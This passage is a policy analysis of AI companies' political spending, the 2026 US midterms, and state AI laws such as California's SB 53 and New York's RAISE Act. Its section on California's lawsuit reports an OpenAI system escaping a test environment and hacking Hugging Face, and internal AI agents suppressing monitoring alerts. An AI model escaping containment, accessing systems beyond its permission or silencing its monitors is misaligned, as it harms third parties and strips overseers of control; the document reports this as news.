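Cars and nuclear power don't fit this sequence. Carmakers first tried to keep control through a commission of the states, which they expected to be weaker than the federal government. The 1966 Act then barred states from setting different standards for the same aspects of a car's performance, but it also gave the whole country rules that most states had lacked. The federal government controlled nuclear power from the start, and in 1971 a court stopped Minnesota from setting stricter limits on radioactive releases than the Atomic Energy Commission's. Companies seem to prefer whichever level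 of government will regulate them less strictly.

Whether preemption makes people less safe depends on whether the higher law sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor requires every state to provide some protection and lets any state provide more, while a ceiling prevents states from going further. States can set either one for their cities, and the Texas law set a ceiling that ended Austin's fingerprint checks.

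## How have AI developers acted in politics, and how have voters responded?

AI developers publicly asked for regulation in 2023, but most of the large ones opposed California's first serious attempt at it a year later. By 2026, AI executives and investors were funding two rival networks of super PACs, one for light regulation and one for stronger safeguards. In close races that November, most of the candidates the networks supported lost. But Democrats won almost everywhere that year, and there is little evidence that voters were punishing the industry for its spending.

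### From asking for rules to opposing a bill

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. Two weeks later he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

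That June, Time reported that OpenAI had privately urged European officials to weaken their planned AI law, arguing that general-purpose systems such as its own shouldn't automatically count as high-risk. Altman could still have sincerely wanted licences for dangerous future models while seeking lighter rules for current ones. But by May 2025 he had changed his mind about licensing, and told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

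The number of organisations lobbying Congress on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 462 in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press's *The public doesn't care about your tech policy and that's a problem*.

The first big fight was over SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans, and the state could have sued them if a model caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks, and Wiener replied that its letter hadn't criticised a single provision. The bill's criminal penalty was for lying to the state, but some investors misleadingly warned that developers could go to prison if other people misused their models.

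Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill by removing a proposed agency and most penalties for unsafe practices that hadn't yet caused harm. After they made many of these changes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he was concerned the bill was too broad and would stifle innovation. Several academics and Democratic members of Congress had also opposed it, so it is unclear how much the companies' lobbying mattered.

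### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profit groups, most of which had criticised its plan to become a more conventional company. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit brought by its co-founder Elon Musk, and said it wanted to know whether he was funding its critics.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home while he was having dinner. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about Encode's funding. Its demand for Calvin's private messages about SB 53, a narrower California safety bill that Encode supported, is much harder to justify. Calvin said Musk had nothing to do with his group's work. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

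The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Calvin first described his experience publicly in October, so any anger his account caused can't have helped pass the law.

### Two networks of super PACs

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in initial funding. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to election filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

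A few months later, two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future and push for stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic has given millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections. That condition may have little effect, because Anthropic's money can cover the non-profit's other costs, leaving more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

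The two sides disagree about who started the fight. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. Public First's supporters see their network as a response to Leading the Future.

Both networks want to influence which rules apply to their donors' companies. Each works through separate Democratic and Republican arms whose names don't mention AI, such as American Mission and Defending Our Values. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's investigation, over $30 million of Leading the Future's money passed through companies recently set up in Delaware, and a watchdog has accused the group of breaking federal disclosure rules by using them.

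AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profits before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Sataua cites a count of only $79 million that went directly into races for 68 House and Senate seats.

### The New York primary

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He was far from the frontrunner, and the attack boosted his campaign, according to Weigel (2025) in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

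Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups that wanted stronger AI rules spent about $19 million supporting him, including about $15 million from Public First. Other outside groups also spent heavily, including on the eventual winner, Micah Lasher, who was backed by $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The total exceeded $40 million, a record for a House primary in that election cycle.

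Lasher won the Democratic primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, but Lasher also supported AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a halt to new data centres.

Critics of Leading the Future think its attack on Bores backfired. Calvin, of Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before the group got involved and came within a few thousand votes of winning. He also noted that the group didn't celebrate. Before the vote, Piper (2026) had argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto industry's methods didn't work for AI. A person familiar with the group's strategy said it was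 unlikely to run another negative campaign like it, according to a news story that Encode AI republished.

The other interpretation is that the attack succeeded. Bores lost, and other politicians saw that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to politicians. By that standard, Public First also meant to show, beyond this race, that it would defend people who wrote AI laws. But it wanted to be able to say that it had elected one, and it could not.

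The result can't settle the matter, because Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. His rise in the polls may have come from voters' resentment of the attack, from the free publicity or from the $19 million. The attack also made Bores the obvious candidate for Public First to support, so it could have helped him by bringing in a rich ally, even if few voters cared who was paying for the advertisements.

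Politicians could also see that candidates who opposed the industry could still win. On the same day, according to Axios, Republican Doug Fiefia won his Utah state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and criticising AI super PACs in his campaign.

### Good results in primaries, poor ones in November

Leading the Future did much better in its other primaries. Three candidates backed by its money or other pro-AI money won their nominations: Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, Darline Graham in South Carolina and Ritchie Torres in New York.

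The broader record was also strong. White's election-night tally in *Election results* covers primary spending by crypto and AI super PACs in 88 seats, without separating the two industries. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 seats, failed in four and had mixed results in four. That success rate is less impressive than it looks, because AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who rarely lose, according to Kovacevich. The eight seats without a clear success were 9% of the total, but 28% of the primary money went to the losing side, so the groups seem to have won mostly in races that took less money to win.

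After New York, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although its network still had $34 million. Sledge found that 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to general-election races that either party might win.

Some donors were also losing interest. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling it "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own political groups (Anastasakos, 2026, *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*).

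Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where AI super PACs went undefeated, according to White.

The contested races were different. The sums in the table come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), and some cover primary spending.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
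| South Carolina, Senate | For Darline Graham (R): $4.8 million, including a pro-data-centre group's spending | None listed | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | For Jared Moskowitz (D): $260,000 | For Scott Singer (R): $857,000 | Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st District | For Aaron Flint (R): $590,000 | None listed | Sam Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | For Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary: $509,000 | None listed | Don Davis (D) |
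| Colorado, 8th District | None listed | Against Gabe Evans (R): $600,000 | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | None listed | For Rhett Marques (R), in his primary: $960,000 | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | For Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary: about $270,000 | Ricketts |

Leading the Future's candidates won one of these four races, and Public First got the result it wanted in two. The two groups took opposite sides only in Florida, where Leading the Future's candidate won with less than a third as much support as the other side had.

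### Did the money backfire?

*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by Maegan Llerena and Theo Oshiro, organisers at the campaign group Make the Road Action, argues that voters across party lines rejected the technology industry's influence. It cites defeated politicians who had taken money from technology companies or their executives.

The simplest alternative explanation is that voters were rejecting Republicans. Democrats won all six races in the table that had a Democratic candidate. In Nebraska, Ricketts ran against an independent. The results can therefore be predicted from each candidate's party, without knowing which AI network supported them. A third group, Alliance for a Better Future, fits the pattern too. White lists its spending on four Republican Senate candidates, in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

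The Democratic wave was large. The country voted about four points more Democratic than public polls had suggested, according to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026). *Election Night 2026* (The Bench, 2026), a memo from a group that supports Democratic candidates, reports that the day after the election, Democrats had won or were leading in 33 seats that Donald Trump had carried by at least ten points. Such a wave was a particular risk for AI money because industry-friendly groups had spent more on Republicans ($18.5 million) than on Democrats ($11 million), according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

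Results in South Carolina and Kansas give no sign of a large backlash effect, though two states with different candidates can't rule out an effect. South Carolina looks like the best evidence for one. Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won by 4.4 points in a state that Trump had carried by about 18, a swing of roughly 22 points. But in Kansas, the Democratic candidate for the Senate did 21 points better than the 2024 result, by The Bench's figures, and AI groups had spent only $81,000 on his opponent. AI-linked groups had spent almost 60 times as much on Graham.

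Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Llerena and Oshiro describe as pro-technology, lost to a progressive challenger in what the news site Punchbowl called an "AI proxy battle". His loss supports their case better than races that the Democratic wave could explain, but it is only one race, and incumbents in safe seats can lose to challengers from their own side for many reasons.

Little of the spending went to close races, so it also could have hurt only a few candidates in November. Some in the industry still seem to have feared a backlash. Llerena and Oshiro say Leading the Future held back because it worried that its support would harm candidates, and Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) describes a group in decline. These accounts are good evidence of what insiders believed, but insiders had no better way than anyone else to separate anger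 at their spending from anger at data centres.

### Electricity bills, jobs and data centres

Data centres had become very unpopular by the autumn of 2026, and voters restricted them in nearly all the local ballot measures that November. Democrats who campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Opposition to data centres does not necessarily reflect a view on who funds super PACs.

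Much of the opposition to data centres was about money. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) cites a TrueDot survey that asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them about data centres. The most common answer was higher electricity bills, at 23%, while 15% chose harm from AI itself. Lundry concludes that the election was about the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of that problem people could see and vote against.

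Many people also feared for their jobs. Llerena and Oshiro heard this on voters' doorsteps, along with complaints about utility bills and technology companies' work for immigration authorities. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes a more general unease. Candidates of both parties were promising to keep phones out of classrooms, after years of politicians promising every pupil a laptop.

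Anger at the industry's influence may also have contributed. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said a feeling that "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, compared with 23% who named data centres. Europeans had felt similarly ignored over GM food. But the complaint is about politicians, and people might feel ignored even if AI companies had never funded a super PAC.

### What the exit polls measured

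Polls seem to differ on how much data centres mattered to voters. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter called AI data centres "crucial". In the TrueDot survey, taken just before the election, only 3% named data centres as the most important issue in their vote.

These answers are consistent because voters can consider several things major factors at once. In NBC's poll, 90% said government corruption was a major factor and 89% said the cost of living was. NBC asked about AI and data centres together, so its figure doesn't separate people who were thinking about a data centre near their home from those who were thinking about the technology.

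Wording alone can change survey results a great deal. TrueDot randomly divided its sample in two and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote; 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. The first approach seems to encourage people to say an issue influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in making the issue look unimportant, but random assignment makes the 24-point difference itself believable.

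Even voters who truthfully call data centres a major factor may have voted the same way without the issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most people who opposed having a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. These exit polls didn't identify people who changed sides because of data centres, which they would need to do to show that the issue changed votes. A poll for the campaign group Climate Power has the same problem. It gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

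Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres. But according to Christian Britschgi's *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026), Democrats who featured the issue in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Britschgi suggests that Democrats struggled to stand out because Republicans had turned against data centres too. Another possibility is that Democrats in harder races were more likely to use the issue.

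### The problem with Newsweek's scorecard

Newsweek rated every member of Congress on a scale from 1 (AI "skeptic") to 5 (AI "booster"). Its article *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 defeated House Republicans were boosters, and concluded that the members most in favour of AI had been the most likely to lose.

We can't draw that conclusion without knowing how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters. Suppose 200 House Republicans stood for re-election and 174 of them, also 87%, were boosters. Then 13 of the 174 boosters (7.5%) and 2 of the 26 others (7.7%) lost, so boosters were no more likely to lose. If only 100 of the 200 were boosters, 13% of them would have lost, compared with 2% of the others. Even then, the comparison would have to allow for how competitive each seat was, because members from swing districts lose more often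 whatever they think about AI.

The article also reports that 60% of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters, but it identifies only two, which is 40%. It seems to have counted Graham as the third because she received so much AI money, which would confuse her record with her donors.

The scorecard is more informative about the parties than about the election. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the two parties had similar averages on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. So data centres had become a strongly partisan issue in Congress, but AI safety rules had not yet become one.

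### What people think of AI companies and regulation

Polls consistently find Americans worried about AI. In March 2026, 57% of voters in an NBC News poll said its risks outweighed its benefits, according to Rogelberg. Rouhandeh reports that more than 75% of people in a CNN poll that September had fears or concerns about its growth. These questions measure what people think of AI, but not how important they consider the issue. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI had gained importance faster than any other but still ranked 29th.

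Support for regulation depends on which options a poll offers. In a poll that Political Bytes (2026) described in May, two-thirds of Americans supported either strict AI regulations or broad principles for the industry. Combining those answers hides the main disagreement, since Leading the Future could accept broad principles while opposing strict rules.

In 2025 Gallup asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup didn't specify the rules or who would enforce them, so people who chose them might still disagree about any particular bill.

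Trust is low, though pollsters often ask about companies in general. In another Gallup survey in 2025, 31% of people said they trusted businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly. The question covered banks and shops that use AI as well as the companies that develop it, so the result can't show whether people distrust OpenAI more than Anthropic, or whether either company's political spending has changed anyone's opinion.

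An experiment could test that by showing people the same AI advertisement and telling only some of them who paid for it, but nobody seems to have published one. The closest evidence is an experiment on political advertising in general, published by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky in 2013. They showed people an outside group's advertisement attacking a candidate. People who also learned who had funded the group were more supportive of the attacked candidate than those who didn't. A similar effect may have helped Bores, who spent months telling New Yorkers who was paying for the attacks on him.

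## What rules has the reaction against AI companies produced so far?

By December 2026 public anger had produced dozens of local limits on data centres, but it had less influence on the laws governing AI models. California and New York wrote those laws mainly on the advice of experts and campaigners, before most voters were paying attention. Rules on children's use of chatbots followed specific deaths. Congress had passed no general AI law, and President Trump and his allies had spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws.

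### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, how the state should regulate the most capable AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended more transparency. One argument it gave was that tobacco and oil companies had known more about the harm their products did than they told the public. Scott Wiener's SB 53 put much of this advice into law. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

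The law covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as an AI system carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

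When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk tests and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months or so, they send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. Any developer of such a model must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

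California doesn't set a standard for the quality of AI companies' safety plans. A company may not lie about its plan or ignore it, but it can write a weak one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as choosing disclosure over restrictions on what models can do.

Industry pressure weakened the bill considerably. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts made "to address opposition concerns". Legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of who is covered, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Two industry groups still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

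The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to all the duties, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion in annual revenue. If the limit were 4% of revenue, as in Europe's privacy law, the maximum would be $20 million for the first company and $800 million for the second.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, told WRVO (2025) that he wanted to avoid a repeat of what the tobacco companies did. They were the first to learn that cigarettes cause cancer, but they kept denying it and selling them.

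In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the act's whole text with wording almost identical to that of California's law. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how legislators won back some of their provisions. Hochul signed the act on 19 December and the agreed amendments the following March. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

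| Provision | Bill the legislature passed | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Main test of who is covered | Cost of the computing | Revenue | Revenue above $500 million, plus the same computing threshold as California |

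The final law otherwise requires much the same plans and reports as California's, but the reporting deadline starts as soon as a developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. New York also created an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law omits the legislators' test based on computing costs, which would have covered AI start-ups with plenty of investment but little revenue, as well as some Chinese companies.

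The final text is closer to what the industry wanted than to what the legislature passed, but that doesn't prove that donations caused the changes. The journalist David Dayen reported that an investor who opposed the bill and a technology trade group had recently held fundraisers for Hochul. The bill's supporters had also held fundraisers for her. Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Matching California's wording also saves companies from following two sets of rules.

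Once California had a law, the industry could ask New York to copy it instead of arguing for no law at all. Illinois has since gone further with SB 315, which adds the independent audits that California dropped, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now endorses the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard. The Carnegie Endowment found that state bills moved from liability towards transparency after SB 1047, partly because of the controversy over that bill.

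Public anger probably played little part in the California and New York laws. Legislators had passed both bills before data centres became a national election issue. Groups such as Encode had a proposal ready, and a panel of experts made California's version more respectable. Voters had a more indirect influence through polls, which already showed that most people favoured some regulation.

It is too early to tell whether these laws reduce harm, because New York's hasn't taken effect and disasters on the scale they cover are rare. The cost of compliance looks acceptable, since developers can meet California's reporting duty with safety documents that many already publish. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws are well suited to preventing companies from concealing risks,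 but they do less about risks that a company has disclosed and decided to accept.

New York has the stronger regulator on paper. Its new office has begun registering developers, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In California, an emergency agency receives incident reports and the attorney general enforces the law. Both states will publish only anonymised summaries of incidents, so the public won't be able to compare companies.

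### California sues OpenAI after a break-in

In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta alleges OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled people about its safety. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous.

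OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published detailed reports since the break-in and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories have the same problem, that is a good reason for rules that cover them all, but a weak defence of OpenAI's own precautions.

The break-in clearly caused this lawsuit. The state began investigating afterward and now calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Bonta, who is elected, may also have noticed how voters felt about AI, but his case would have been much weaker without the break-in.

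Bonta's main claims are public nuisance and deception, which California could have brought without SB 53. Public nuisance law lets a state act against conduct that endangers the community, and states have used it against opioid makers with mixed results. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Under the committee's description of the bill, an incident that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would be reportable only if a model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The release ban that New York dropped might not have helped either, because the break-in happened during testing.

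Part of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's publications. In October the company reported that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. If prosecutors use voluntary reports this way, companies may become less candid in them. This is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, as long as the law requires enough detail that a company can't comply by saying very little.

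No court has ruled on the claims. If Bonta wins, a judge could order specific changes to how OpenAI tests its models, which might address the hazard better than a fine would. But the order would bind only OpenAI and might not come for years.

### Limits on data centres

The strictest limits so far apply to data centres. On 3 November 2026 voters decided 41 local measures on them, and the industry lost 40. Places in thirteen states held such votes, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Many were in Ohio, where some measures prohibited large data centres or restricted them through zoning, and others blocked a rezoning that a particular project needed. Ten Ohio cities and villages amended their charters to restrict the largest data centres, several with more than 70% of the vote.

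Statewide moratoria on new construction are still mostly promises. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, reports that the incoming governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised them. Maine's next governor has called for one too. All four governors take office in January, and a lasting moratorium will generally need the legislature's support.

Public anger was the main cause here, although much of it was about electricity bills rather than misconduct by AI companies. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor quoted by Mansoor, thinks the votes gave people a tangible way to fight back against the technology industry. Few citizens can influence how OpenAI tests a model, but residents of a small Ohio city can change the city's charter, and the company can't stop them by lobbying Congress.

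Keeping a data centre out of a town protects residents from noise and the loss of land. It protects them less from higher electricity bills, because a utility usually spreads its costs over a large area. Suppose a new data centre requires $60 million a year in grid upgrades, and the utility charges two million households $30 each to cover it. If a town of 5,000 households rejects the project and the company builds 20 miles away in the same utility's territory, the town's households still pay a total of $150,000 a year.

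State utility regulators can address the bills more directly by making data centres pay for the upgrades they need. Georgia elects its utility commission, and Democrats won control of it in November for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which electricity bills were a major issue.

Local restrictions on data centres do little about how models behave. A zoning board has no means of checking whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and a company can train a model in one state and offer it over the internet in all the others. If enough places refuse data centres, computing power might become scarce enough to slow AI development. But that would slow careful and careless developers alike, and some would build abroad instead.

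Communities that block data centres lose mainly tax revenue and construction jobs, though they lose less revenue where tax breaks are generous. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state $3.3 billion. Charter amendments should outlast ordinary council decisions, because reversing an amendment usually takes another public vote. A state legislature could still override them, as Texas's did with Austin's rules on ride-hailing.

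### Chatbots and children

California's law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, was one of more than a dozen AI laws the state enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Companies must make clear that a chatbot is a machine if users might be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York began enforcing similar duties in November 2025.

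The main cause was a series of teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots, which led to lawsuits by their parents and testimony to legislators. Courts have not yet decided how far the chatbots were responsible. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025, saying it might in effect ban children from using chatbots. At least eight states have also sued OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, Boone reports, mostly under laws that apply to any company.

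These rules fit the hazard fairly well because they govern what a chatbot does in a conversation. Nobody has yet shown that they reduce self-harm, and a reminder every three hours may do little for a teenager who relies on a chatbot.

### Attempts to override the state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a huge budget bill. This was quiet politics, since few voters read budget bills. LawAI said the moratorium would replace the state laws it blocked with "essentially nothing". Republican governors, state attorneys general and campaigners for children's safety objected, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

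Supporters tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed to get a moratorium into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. It can only direct federal agencies to use their existing powers, and courts decide whether the state law survives.

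In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation already overrides some state AI laws where they conflict, even though Congress has never said so. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state laws this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

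Colorado's 2024 law aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notifying people. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change even without a court ruling, but they weren't the only reason. The state had already postponed the original law in 2025, and its governor had doubted it from the beginning.

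A more serious proposal came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their first draft, in June 2026, would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still protect children and apply their general laws, so the bill should not affect most state rules on chatbots and children.

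In return for limiting what states can demand in advance, the bill would give the federal government a power that no state has. The government could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, according to Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

### The outgoing and incoming Congress

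The outgoing Congress seems unlikely to pass the bill, which has been waiting in committee since July. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Separate talks between Senate Democrats and Republicans had stalled by the end of that month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

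Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senator Chris Van Hollen is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the party in the Senate. Van Hollen's plan includes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a special committee on AI and wants the next leader to have a plan on the first day. In a letter, he also suggests considering a ban on AI systems that improve themselves (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). None of the party's plans, which the Associated Press covered on 4 December in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), is law yet.

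More visible debate could also change who influences the result. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticise Schumer for doing much of the Senate's AI work in private in 2023. Private meetings can help the parties compromise, but they also favour the people invited to them.

Democrats still have reason to compromise. Hickenlooper expects them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. Republicans are likely to demand some preemption in return for their votes. On 19 November Trahan proposed that the federal rules set a minimum that states could exceed.

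A federal floor is simple to apply when the rule is a single number. If a federal law required developers to report incidents within seven days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand and California's 15-day deadline would not. A floor is harder to apply if one state requires faster reports, another requires outside audits, and federal law requires a little of both. Somebody would have to decide which law protects people more, and companies would have good reason to ask a court.

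## What do the earlier cases imply for how AI developers act in politics?

The earlier cases suggest that AI developers risk the most by hiding what they know about dangers, and less by spending openly on elections. They also suggest that a company can improve its reputation without improving safety rules, and sometimes while weakening them. Both conclusions are tentative because AI differs from the older technologies in ways that could change how a backlash works.

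### How well do the comparisons fit?

AI resembles the earlier technologies in several ways. A few companies build the most capable models, much as a few carmakers dominated the American market in the 1960s. Outsiders can't easily check a model's safety, just as they couldn't check a reactor's cooling system. Some of AI's promoters also work in government. By May 2025, leading figures from the technology industry held top posts overseeing AI and cryptocurrency, according to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025).

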